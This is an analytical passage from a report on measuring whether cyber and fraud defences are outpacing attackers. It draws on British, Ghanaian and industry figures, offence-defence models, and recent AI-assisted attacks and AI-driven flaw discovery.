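Manual fallback means people do the machine's work, which takes staff time. Suppose 3,000 people a day make a new claim and a manual identity check takes 20 minutes (again, invented figures). That is 1,000 hours of work a day, or about 167 staff with six hours each on the phone, more than a quarter of the 600 extra people in the British case. Staff also need to practise doing the job by hand, or they forget how.

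Partial service keeps the most important function running while work for the others accumulates. Kensington and Chelsea, a London council, took all its systems offline after a cyber attack in late 2025. By July 2026 it had 94% of them running again but was still working through backlogs in several services, according to the council's *Nearly all Council services restored following cyber attack* (2026). The date a website returns is therefore a poor measure of when a service has recovered. In the resilience curve from the chapter on national capacity, Q(t) should measure completed cases rather than the number of working computers.

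Deliberate delays and identity checks inconvenience honest people. Since October 2024, British law has let banks hold a suspicious payment for up to four working days. If a bank holds 1,000 payments and 50 of them are frauds averaging £2,000, it can save its customers £100,000 by delaying 950 honest payments, or about £105 for each honest payment delayed. That looks worthwhile if the honest payments are holiday deposits, but less so if someone is waiting to complete a house purchase.

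Triage, or dealing with the most urgent cases first, can prevent the worst outcomes, but it can't make a backlog smaller. An office that receives 20 urgent and 100 ordinary cases a month, and can handle 100 in total, could deal with every urgent case on time, but its ordinary backlog would grow by 20 a month. After a year, an ordinary case would wait three months. If staff judge urgency by how loudly people complain, they will delay the cases of people who are worst at complaining.

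Spare staff cost money all year and look idle for most of it, so they are easy to cut when budgets are tight. They can also be too few for a large surge. Britain's 600 extra staff could answer 18,000 calls a day if each took 30, but 84,000 calls would come in if 1% of Universal Credit claimants rang on the same day. The extra staff helped because payments continued, so most claimants had no need to ring.

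Insurance spreads a loss over many firms and works best when they don't all claim at once. An insurer with 1,000 clients who each have a 1% chance of claiming expects ten claims a year. If claims were independent, it would need to prepare for 19, but with a correlation of 0.1 between them it would need to prepare for 105, as with the office breakdowns in the earlier example. The insurer can hold larger reserves and charge more, or exclude disasters that hit many clients at once. Lloyd's of London has required its cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks since 2023, so a client may not know whether it has cover until somebody identifies the attacker. After the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, the analytics firm Parametrix estimated that America's biggest companies had lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of it.

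### Refunds for payment fraud

Compensation moves a loss from the victim to somebody who can bear it better. Britain has gone further than most countries in requiring it. Since 7 October 2024, its banks and payment firms have had to refund most people whom a fraudster tricks into making a transfer, up to £85,000 and normally within five working days. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, which gives the receiving bank a reason to stop criminals from opening accounts. Firms can deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who were grossly careless, but not if the customers were vulnerable. The rule doesn't cover cash, card or international payments.

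The Payment Systems Regulator reported that firms returned 86% of eligible losses in the first three months. In 2023, under an older voluntary scheme, victims got back about 62% of all losses of this kind. The newer figure leaves out losses that the rule doesn't cover, so the two aren't quite comparable, but victims are probably better off.

There is much less evidence that the rule reduced fraud. According to UK Finance, the banks' trade body, losses from these scams fell by 2% in 2024, to £451 million, then rose by 12% year on year in the first half of 2025, although the number of cases fell. Nobody knows what losses would have been without the rule. An assessor should record refunds separately from losses, because a country could refund every victim without preventing any fraud, and the criminal industry could keep growing.

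### Card fraud and antibiotic resistance

Societies have lived with some chronic harms for decades, and card fraud is among the better managed. When Britain introduced cards with chips and PINs in the mid-2000s, criminals moved to phone and internet purchases. Losses on those purchases rose from about £151 million in 2004 to £328 million in 2008. Total card fraud reached about £610 million that year, roughly 12p of every £100 spent. By 2018 it had risen to £671 million, but because people were spending much more by card, this was only about 8p per £100. By 2023 the total had fallen to £551 million.

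Banks never eliminated card fraud, but they limited it because they usually had to refund the customer, so the firms that could improve the system were also the ones losing money. They could also count their losses and replace a stolen card within days.

Harm that society can absorb can still be expensive. Filters made email usable despite spam, but they cost money. Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated in 2012 that spam cost American firms and consumers about $20 billion a year, while spammers worldwide earned about $200 million.

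Society has handled antibiotic resistance less well. Each course of antibiotics helps the patient but also slightly helps resistant bacteria spread, which harms other people years later. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance in his 1945 Nobel lecture, but doctors and farmers kept overusing antibiotics, and companies developed few new kinds after the 1980s. The World Health Organization found that resistance rose between 2018 and 2023 in more than 40% of the drug-bacterium combinations it monitored. A 2024 study in *The Lancet* estimated that resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and forecast 1.91 million a year by 2050.

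Some AI harms resemble card fraud, and others resemble resistance. A bank can count and refund the transfers that people make after hearing a cloned voice. When fakes make people doubt genuine recordings, no firm has to cover the loss, and the lost trust can't be replaced the way a bank replaces a card. I expect the second kind of harm to be harder to limit, though two precedents are weak evidence for a general rule.

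### Adaptation or getting used to harm

A society that complains less about a harm may have adapted to it or merely got used to it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described the second process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). From 1981, engineers found damage that the design didn't allow for in the rubber seals of the space shuttle's booster rockets. They studied it, judged it acceptable and flew again. Each safe return made the damage seem more normal, and when worse damage appeared, they compared it with the last flight instead of the original design. On a cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed and seven astronauts died. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. In her account, most of the people involved were following the rules, which makes the process hard to catch.

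| What to check | Adaptation | Getting used to harm |
|---|---|---|
| The limit on acceptable harm | Stays put after a breach, or somebody gives new evidence for moving it | Moves to fit the latest loss |
| Temporary cuts in service | Have an end date and a review | Become permanent without a check on who lost out |
| The next shock of the same size | Does less damage | Does the same damage and gets less attention |
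| Reports of harm | Fall along with losses in surveys of victims | Fall while the surveys show no change |

The last row is the easiest to test. If fraud reports drop from 10,000 to 6,000 in a year, but surveys find as many victims as before, 4,000 people have probably stopped bothering to report.

After a criminal attack on the agency that pays for legal aid in England and Wales, emergency measures kept lawyers paid while its systems were offline, according to UK Parliament's *Response to Legal Aid Agency cyber attack* (2026). Ministers then said recovery alone was not enough and asked for faster replacement of the old technology. Solicitor News' *Legal aid systems restored after cyberattack as ministers push faster reform* adds that a senior official credited the restoration work with changes that might otherwise have taken years. The response counts as adaptation only if the new systems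 arrive.

A more doubtful example is the Department for Work and Pensions, which has made permanent some measures that reduce the support jobcentres give to Universal Credit claimants, according to a committee transcript from UK Parliament. This could be sensible triage if the staff now do something more useful, but an assessor would need to know what happened to the claimants who lost the support. Similarly, the British government admitted in January 2026 that it could not meet its target of securing all its organisations against known weaknesses by 2030. Replacing that target with a realistic, funded one would be an improvement, but without a new target, the weaknesses would come to be accepted as normal.

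### Stable averages and uneven losses

Suppose households in the richer and poorer halves of a country each lose an average of £20 a year to AI-assisted fraud. Then the banks that serve richer customers buy better detection, and criminals target poorer households instead. The next year, the richer half loses £5 per household and the poorer half loses £35. The national average is still £20, but poorer households' losses have risen by 75%.

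Antibiotic resistance has followed this pattern. The *Lancet* study put deaths from resistance at 1.06 million in 1990 and 1.14 million in 2021. But over that period, deaths among children under five fell by more than half, largely because fewer of them caught serious infections, while deaths among people over 70 rose by more than 80%. The death rate also varied by region. An earlier *Lancet* study estimated it at 27.3 per 100,000 people in western sub-Saharan Africa and 6.5 in Australasia in 2019.

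Advice to the public can widen such gaps. After the British attack, Britain's AI minister suggested that people might open a second bank account to "add a bit of resilience", according to Semblen. This is reasonable advice for someone with savings to divide, but useless to someone whose only income is the late benefit. Young (2026) warns in *DWP cyber attack prompts warning over scam texts to claimants* that fraudsters may also pose as the department after an attack. Their messages will be most convincing to people who are waiting for money.

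An assessor can look for these shifts by breaking down losses and waiting times by income, disability, age and region, and by comparing each loss with the victim's income. A country that sets a limit on total harm can set another for the worst-hit tenth of its population. Harm can also shift between countries. If rich countries' banks become harder to rob, attackers may turn to places with fewer defenders, and a worldwide average would show no change.

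## Choosing measures of whether defence is outpacing attack

If a bank blocks a larger share of scams than it did last year but its customers lose more money to them, whether defence is gaining on attack depends on which measure the assessor chooses. People who choose after seeing the figures can usually find a measure that supports the conclusion they prefer.

### Attempts, successes and losses

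The total can be split into three factors:

total harm = attempts × success rate × loss per success

Here is the bank's year with invented figures.

| Factor | Question it helps answer | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | How often do criminals try? | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Success rate | How often do defences fail? | 1% | 0.5% |
| Loss per success | How much does each failure cost? | $400 | $400 |
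| Total harm | How much must people absorb? | $4 million | $6 million |

Attempts tripled and the success rate halved, so harm rose by half even though defence improved per attempt. The success rate helps in deciding whether a safeguard was worth buying, but society has to absorb the total harm.

Even the halved success rate may have nothing to do with defence. When attempts become easier to make, criminals also try people who are unlikely to fall for them. If the original million attempts still succeed 1% of the time and the extra two million succeed 0.25% of the time, there are 10,000 + 5,000 = 15,000 successes, which is 0.5% of three million, even though the bank's defences haven't changed. One way to check whether defences have improved is to send the same set of test scams to similar customers every year.

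Attempts are the hardest factor to count. CERT.LV, Latvia's cyber incident response team, runs a filter that blocks malicious websites. Its *Activity review Q2 2026* (2026) reports that the filter and the team's preventive work stopped more than 5 million attempts to reach such sites in the first half of 2026, 6.5 times as many as a year earlier. That could mean more attacks or a better filter. The team also stopped 1,166 fraud campaigns in the second quarter, 900 more than in the first, after improving its automated detection. Better detection probably explains part of that increase.

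### Ghana's reported losses

Ghana's Cyber Security Authority recorded 61 cases of fraudsters posing as restaurants and food vendors in the first half of 2025 and 112 in the first half of 2026, while losses rose from GH¢84,592 to GH¢296,084 (MyJoyOnline, 2026). This 3.5-fold rise in losses reflects an 84% rise in cases and a 91% rise in the average loss per case. Nobody counted the attempts, so the figures can't show whether Ghanaians became harder to fool.

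The national figures are much more dramatic.

| | All of 2025 | January–September 2025 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed incidents | 4,604 | 3,286 | 4,938 |
| Reported losses | GH¢22.5 million | GH¢19.3 million | GH¢209.7 million |
| Loss per incident | about GH¢4,900 | about GH¢5,900 | about GH¢42,500 |

Between the first nine months of 2025 and the nine months in the last column, incidents rose by half and losses rose nearly elevenfold, using MyJoyOnline's figures for the 2025 period. Graphic Online's *Ghana records GH¢209m in cybercrime losses in nine months* (2026) compares the last column with the first, which covers twelve months, so incidents appear to have risen by only 7% and losses about ninefold.

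*CYBERCRIME IS NOT SMART WORK* (2026), on the Cyber Security Authority's website, confirms the 4,604 incidents. The loss totals come from press reports of what the authority's officials said. The breakdown by type of incident is less reliable. Online fraud made up 47% of incidents in 2025 according to Graphic Online, but 39% according to the authority's website. Graphic Online also puts cyberbullying at 9% of that year's incidents, or about 410 cases, while a white paper described by Academic City, a Ghanaian university, puts it at 22% for January to September alone, or about 720 cases. The full-year count can't be lower than the nine-month count unless somebody reclassified cases or made a mistake.

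Most of the rise in losses came from the sevenfold rise in loss per incident, which a few very large cases may explain. According to *Nearly GH¢10m lost to online fraud in six months* (2026), another agency, the Data Protection Commission, reported online fraud losses of just under GH¢10 million for the first half of 2026. If both agencies were counting the same thing, which is far from certain, about GH¢200 million of the losses came between July and September. The number of incidents did not jump in those months. The Cyber Security Authority's *2026 National Cyber Security Awareness Month launched to Build Digital Trust* (2026) gives 3,876 incidents up to the end of July, about 554 a month, and the later total implies about 531 a month in August and September.

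A few cases can strongly affect total reported losses. In New Zealand, 49 incidents accounted for 91% of the direct losses reported to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in the second quarter of 2026 (NCSC, *Incidents and referrals*, 2026). Losses fell by 52% from the previous quarter, while the number of reports fell by only 3% (NCSC, *Quarter Two Cyber Security Insights 2026*, 2026). Losses had more than doubled in the third quarter of 2025, which NCSC (2025) attributed to a small number of large reports.

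If a single theft had cost GH¢170 million (an invented figure), Ghana's other incidents would have averaged about GH¢8,000 each, a 37% rise from the year before instead of a sevenfold one. Ghana's total has also changed sharply before. It was GH¢49.5 million in the first half of 2023 alone (Arthur-Mensah, 2023, *Ghana records GH¢49.5m losses through cyber fraud in first half of 2023*) and GH¢23.3 million in all of 2024 (The Ghana Report, 2025, *GH₵15m lost to cyberfraud in first-half 2025*).

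Growth in digital payments can't explain the rise, because mobile money would have had to grow elevenfold in a year for losses per cedi transacted to stay the same. The authority also sees only part of the problem. Banks and payment firms recorded 24,778 fraud cases in 2025, nearly 14 times the 1,799 online frauds that the authority confirmed, though some of the banks' cases may not have happened online.

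The published totals don't show how much AI contributed, because they don't separate cases by whether criminals used it. Officials have named deepfake scams as an emerging threat, but the Cyber Security Authority's *CSA holds media launch for 2026 National Cyber Security Awareness Month* (2026) also mentions business email compromise, which can produce very large losses without any AI. In these frauds, criminals take over or imitate a company's email account and send false invoices. OCCRP's *AI Fuels 55% of African Cybercrimes as Losses Top $480 Million* (2026) reports INTERPOL's finding that AI contributed to 55% of reported cybercrimes in 26 African countries. Even if that share holds for Ghana, it is a share of incidents, not of money lost, and one invoice fraud can cost victims more than a thousand restaurant scams do. The published totals also end before the November attacks on Ghanaian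 banks, although The New Statesman's *Cyberattacks disrupt mobile banking and money services in Ghana* (2026) reports the two together.

### Why more effort on both sides can help attackers first

AI makes it cheaper for attackers and defenders alike to search for software flaws, so it might seem that the two effects should cancel out. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that they usually don't. In their model, a program contains N flaws. An attacker who puts in A units of effort finds A of them, and a defender who puts in D units finds D. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

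A × (N − D) / N

as long as neither side's effort exceeds N. Here is the result for a program with 100 flaws when both sides put in the same effort.

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender missed | Usable flaws | Attacker's effort per usable flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 90 | 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 0% | 0 | – |

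At low effort, attackers and defenders rarely find the same flaw, so more searching mostly gives the attacker more to use. At high effort, the defender has found nearly every flaw, so the attacker has few left to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. A wall along half a border does little good because the invader can go around it, so the second half is worth much more than the first.

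The attacker's effort per usable flaw, shown in the last column, rises all the way down the table. An assessor who tracked only this measure would conclude that defence was gaining as effort rose from 10 to 50, even though the number of usable flaws nearly tripled.

The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until none are left. Relaxing the first assumption would help defenders. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, and attackers lose the advantage of secrecy when defenders also find a flaw. The second assumption is a bigger problem because developers constantly add code, which can contain new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to gain a decisive advantage only if defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

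In the model, a flaw also counts as closed once the defender has found it, an assumption curl's maintainers would dispute. If the defender has found 90 flaws but repaired only 45, an attacker who also finds 90 can use about 50 of them instead of 9.

The overlap method for estimating unrecorded incidents can also show roughly where a program is in the table. If an independent team finds 50 flaws and the maintainers already knew about 10 of them, the maintainers have probably found about 20% of all the flaws, and equal growth in effort would still help attackers. If the maintainers had found more than 50%, equal growth would help defenders. The estimate would be distorted if the team and the maintainers used the same tools, just as estimates of unrecorded incidents are distorted when the incident lists draw on the same newspapers.

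Fraud may never reach the bottom of the table, because criminals can keep inventing stories and banks can't prepare customers for all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe themselves doubt that the pattern applies to missile defence.

### Healey's work on whether defenders are winning

Most security measurements describe one product or one company. In *Is Cyberspace Becoming More Defensible and Resilient?*, Jason Healey of Columbia University examines whether defenders are winning across cyberspace as a whole and groups the evidence under three headings.

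- Threat: are defenders disrupting attackers at scale?
- Vulnerability: are defenders reducing their own weaknesses?
- Impact: are the financial and national-security costs rising or falling?

These three measures correspond loosely to attempts, success rate and total harm. Having all three helps because if harm falls while attackers become more numerous and systems get weaker, the most likely explanations are luck and missing data.

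In an email to Schneier that appears in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, Healey advises sorting the many available measurements into such a framework, paying more attention to trends than to exact values, and starting with data that security companies already publish. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, compares this focus on trends to central banking. If inflation is high and rising, the bank should act whether the latest figure is 7.6% or 7.8%.

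This is sensible for a field that had no shared measure, but Ghana's figures show the limits of relying on trends. Their curve has a very clear shape, but a handful of cases may have produced it. Inflation figures are more dependable because statisticians price a similar basket of goods each month. A security company's figures come from its own customers, who change from year to year and can usually afford protection.

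Some measures may not change even when defence improves. *Is Defense Winning?* (Healey, Jain and Dab, 2024) quotes an old assessment that no known "red team", a group hired to attack a system as a test, had ever failed. As long as every team gets in, the success rate stays at 100%, even if getting in becomes much harder. Recording how many days each team needed would show an improvement much sooner.

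### How long defenders have before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, argued in 2025 that trying to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading is the wrong approach to misuse. She proposed using the adaptation buffer, the time before a capability spreads, to prepare.

How much a society can do in that time depends on how fast it repairs things. If defenders fix half of the remaining weak systems every two months, the share still exposed after t months is

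(1/2)^(t/2)

After three months 35% of systems are still exposed, and after six months 12.5% are. Halving the buffer from six months to three therefore almost triples the number of systems exposed when attackers get the capability.

In practice, defenders rarely start on the first day. If they need two months to notice the new capability and agree on a response, a six-month buffer leaves 25% of systems exposed and a three-month buffer leaves 71%. If instead they start at once but a tenth of systems are too old to fix, the shares are 21% and 42%. An assessor therefore needs local figures for the delay before work begins, the speed of repair and the share of systems that nobody can repair, as well as the length of the buffer.

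The gap between closed and open-weight models is a rough guide to the buffer's length. Besides the Singapore document's 3 to 12 months, Epoch AI put the gap at about a year in late 2024 and at about three months on average in October 2025. Epoch AI used different methods for the two estimates, so they don't prove that the gap shrank that much. An average across many tests can also mislead, because someone preparing for AI-assisted hacking needs to know the gap in hacking ability, which may be longer or shorter than the gap in mathematics.

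A leak can end the buffer early. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began sharing it with researchers on request.

A faster fall in the cost of training can also shorten the buffer. Suppose the first developer to reach a capability spends $100 million, and a smaller firm can afford $10 million. The smaller firm has to wait until the cost has fallen tenfold. If that takes one year instead of two, the buffer shrinks from two years to one.

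But falling costs don't always shorten the buffer, because the leaders' budgets may grow too. If the next capability first appears in a model that cost $1 billion, the firm with $10 million has to wait for costs to fall a hundredfold, which takes two years even at the faster rate. Training costs also matter less when a rich company releases its model's weights, since criminals can then use the capability without paying to train anything. For misuse, the buffer usually depends on the best-funded developer willing to release its weights.

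### Five measures and their weaknesses

No single measure covers attempts, successes and losses, so an assessor needs several that are unlikely to mislead in the same way.

| Measure | Direction that favours defence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's cost per success | Up | Attacks may still pay if each success brings in more money |
| Time to exploit a flaw against time to repair it | Exploits take longer, repairs take less time | Publishing a repair doesn't install it, and an average hides the slowest organisations |
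| Unrepaired backlog | Down | Staff can close reports without fixing anything, and a better search makes the backlog grow |
| Detection and recovery time | Down | Breaches that nobody discovers have no detection time |
| Loss per person exposed | Down | New users who rarely use a service lower the average, and a stable average can hide heavy losses in one group |

The attacker's cost per success can fall even when defences get better. Suppose, for illustration, that a scam call costs a gang $2 and works once in 1,000 tries, so each success costs $2,000. If AI callers cut the cost of a call to 10 cents and better defences halve the success rate, each success costs $200. If the average victim loses $500, the scam used to lose money and is now profitable, so attempts are likely to increase.

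Repair times also need to be compared with how soon attackers can exploit a flaw. Suppose organisations used to patch half of their systems within 30 days of learning about a flaw, and attackers could exploit it from day 5, when 89% of systems were still exposed. If organisations now patch half within 20 days but attackers can exploit the flaw from day 1, 97% of systems are exposed when attacks become possible. Measured by patching time alone, this change would count as a one-third improvement.

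Falling detection times can overstate improvements in defence. Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins, found that in 2011 intruders in its cases had typically been inside a network for 416 days before anyone discovered them. By 2024 it was 11 days. Some of that drop is due to better defence, but some is due to ransomware gangs, who lock up a victim's files and reveal themselves by demanding payment. It helps to separate the breaches that defenders found from those the attackers revealed.

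### False signs of success

A fall in reports may only mean that fewer victims came forward. Ghana's Cyber Security Authority received 14,425 contacts from the public in the first nine months of 2025, or about 4,800 a quarter, and about 8,900 in the last quarter. Ghana's cyber security awareness month is October, which may have prompted some of the last quarter's contacts. If contacts had then dropped back to 4,800 the following quarter, the fall would have looked like a success even if crime hadn't changed.

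Attackers may also have moved to weaker targets. Suppose big banks cut their customers' fraud losses from $80 million to $40 million, while losses at small lenders rise from $20 million to $70 million. The big banks can truthfully report that they halved fraud losses, but the total has risen from $100 million to $110 million. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense’s Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* distinguishes contests between one attacker and one defender from the balance across all attackers and defenders. One bank's success is weak evidence about that wider balance, so the figures should include other targets attackers might move to.

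Spending and activity do not by themselves show capacity. The cost of a new security centre, for example, doesn't show whether anyone answers its phone at night. Ghana's police cited an operation, coordinated by Interpol, that led to 68 arrests, the seizure of 835 devices and the tracing of more than $450,000 in losses. Ghana recorded losses of about $17.6 million in the first nine months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Ghanaian official urges stronger cybersecurity as cybercrime grows* (2026), and $450,000 is under 3% of that. To count the arrests as progress, an assessor would need evidence that attacks fell afterwards and that other gangs didn't take over the work.

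### A test fixed in advance

An assessor can avoid picking a flattering measure by publishing the test before the results exist. Suppose a country wants to know whether its defence against payment fraud is gaining on attackers. Before the end of 2026, it could announce that it will compare 2028 with 2026, using bank records and a yearly survey of victims. It would set the thresholds for a meaningful change wider than the normal variation in its own figures.

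| Result in 2028, compared with 2026 | Counts for defence | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Total losses, corrected for inflation and unreported cases | Down by 20% or more | Up by 20% or more |
| The same total without the ten largest cases | Down by 20% or more | Up by 20% or more |
| Success rate of 2,000 planted scams | Down by a quarter or more | Up by a quarter or more |
| Cases still waiting for a refund or a decision | No more than in 2026 | Up by 20% or more |
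| Losses among the poorest tenth of households | No higher than in 2026 | Up by 20% or more |

The country also has to decide how to combine the rows. Under one possible rule, defence is gaining if both totals count for it and no other row counts against it. Attack is gaining if both totals count against defence. Any other result is undecided. Under this rule, defence doesn't count as gaining in a year when total losses rose, even if the success rate fell, so the bank from the start of the chapter could not claim that defence was gaining.

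If an agency changes its definition of fraud, it should count cases under both definitions for a year so that earlier and later figures can be compared. If the survey reaches too few people to detect a 20% change, the result is undecided, however good it looks. Criminals will change their methods between 2026 and 2028, so the planted scams should include a fixed set for comparison and a new set based on current attacks, with results reported separately. To find out what AI contributed, investigators have to record its role in each case from the beginning, because they can rarely reconstruct it two years later.

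Ghana would probably fail on total losses with its 2025 and 2026 figures, since a change in reporting alone is unlikely to explain an elevenfold rise. But the overall result would be undecided, because the published figures don't include the total without the ten largest cases. The Cyber Security Authority could make it possible to calculate that total by publishing the ten largest losses for each year, without naming the victims.

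## Applying the measures to cyberattacks, fraud and biological threats

The verdict on Ghana was undecided because one figure was missing. Dozens of security companies publish figures on cyberattacks, but many of them also sell defenses against them. Biological attacks are so rare that there is almost nothing to count.

### Exploiting and repairing known flaws

Google's Mandiant tracks how soon attackers exploit a software flaw after its patch is released. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates −7 days for 2025, which means that exploitation began, on average, a week before a patch was available. Prompt patching can still help, because a few very early attacks can pull the average below zero. If attackers exploited one flaw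 100 days before its patch and nine others three days after, the average would be about −7 days, but an organisation that patched within two days would still be safe from attacks on nine of the ten flaws.

Most organisations are much slower than that. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports on a yearly study by Verizon, an American telecoms company, for the 12 months to October 2025. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. More than 13,000 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers have already used, down from 38% a year earlier.

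The main reason seems to be volume. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, describes data that his employer, the security company Qualys, gave Verizon. The number of repairs needed, counting each flaw on each machine, grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. After four weeks, 184 million were still open, compared with 31 million at the start of the period. The median repair still took nine days. Verizon's figure is probably higher because it counts a flaw as fully patched only when the last machine is repaired.

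The backlog grew sixfold even though the share of the total still open fell from 45% to 35%. That share was lower in 2024, at 27%. Some of the backlog's growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines. Qualys also sells the automated repair that Abbasi recommends.

Intruders are also moving faster once inside a network. CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, measures "breakout time", how long criminals take to get from the first machine they break into to another.

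| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average breakout time | about 48 minutes | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| Median time before anyone discovers an intruder | 11 days | 14 days | Kutscher |
| Intrusions that the victim noticed first | 43% | 52% | Kutscher |

Only the last row favours defence. The middle row looks worse than it is because long-running espionage and North Korean workers with false identities raised the median.

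AI can't explain most of this. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that Verizon's data end before the surge in AI-assisted searches for security flaws, and Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI. CrowdStrike counted 89% more operations by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025, but that count could rise when existing gangs start using AI, even if they attack no more often.

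Attackers continued to exploit flaws quickly in the first half of 2026, when 88% of attacks on flaws with public exploit code began within 48 hours of the code's release, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026). Assessors should be careful when comparing CrowdStrike's 2026 totals with earlier ones, because the company now includes automated attacks, which it used to leave out, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026).

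### Britain's warning about AI-assisted attacks

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers are using software built for security testing, in which AI agents search a target for weaknesses. The agents work fast, try everything and cost little to run. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the centre thinks ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw. The attack on Britain's benefits services came two days after the centre's report.

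Three weeks earlier, the centre had described a large increase in the flaws companies were finding but no matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Both statements can be true. AI may be helping attackers mainly with old flaws that nobody repaired, while the newly found ones have yet to cause much trouble. Some AI-assisted attacks may also have replaced manual ones. The centre gave no totals in either statement, so "marked" could mean a rise of 50% or 500%.

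An attacker used hundreds of AI agents against PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, and broke into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. Hinton (2026) reports in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* that the campaign reached 395 organisations in 48 countries. GuidePoint, a security company, concludes that insurers should stop assuming that small organisations are safe because they aren't worth an attacker's time.

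Current attack tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but defenders may lose this advantage if somebody builds quieter ones. On 1 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, although nobody had planted a flaw for them to find.

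### Finding a flaw, writing a repair and installing it

The same models can help defenders, but only if a flaw goes through three steps. Somebody has to find it, somebody has to write a repair, and every organisation that uses the software has to install that repair. Suppose defenders find 90% of the dangerous flaws in a program and write repairs for 80% of those (invented figures), and organisations install 26% of the repairs, as with the flaws on the US government's list. Then the share of flaws closed is

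0.9 × 0.8 × 0.26 = 19%

Finding every flaw would raise this only to 21%. Doubling the installation rate would raise it to 37%.

AI has helped defenders most with finding software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source projects early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to everyone, so that they could search their own software before attackers had a similar model. Mozilla used it to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser and fixed them in a single release. But when Anthropic announced the programme, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the possible flaws the model had found across all projects. Mozilla has paid engineers and a browser that updates itself on most people's computers, but few projects have both paid engineers and automatic updates.

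By the autumn, repairs were coming faster. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month, and big technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. Attackers can learn from each repair where the flaw was, so an organisation that doesn't install it can be less safe than before. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the British centre's technology chief, had warned organisations to prepare for such a "patch wave". Other projects are struggling with the first two steps. *Security Stagflation*, from the Center for Internet Security, describes reporting programmes that closed because reports of flaws arrived faster than anyone could deal with them.

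Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to rule out a whole class of software flaws, rather than looking for them one at a time. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs in them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) compares this work with seL4, an operating system kernel that took 20 person-years to verify.

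A proof covers only the property someone chose to prove. One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't rule out crashes on larger inputs, or attacks that use a stolen password. If the library had to be repaired to complete the proof, people running an older copy don't benefit until they update. Still, verification could eventually reduce the number of repairs organisations have to install, which none of the faster ways of finding flaws will do.

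### Weaknesses in cryptography

Some flaws are in the mathematics that software relies on to keep data secret and prove who sent it, and these can be much harder to repair. In July 2026 Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge, which experts had studied for two years. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys and took 60 hours and about $100,000 to find, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. This was a clear success for defence, because nobody had deployed HAWK and so nobody had to replace it.

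Older encryption methods are already built into devices that people will keep for years. In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old form of encryption. One can be used to bypass older protections on digital signatures. A company can replace RSA on its website fairly easily, but it may have to send an engineer to replace it in a lift or a pacemaker monitor.

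Experts disagree about what to do with such findings. In early December The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

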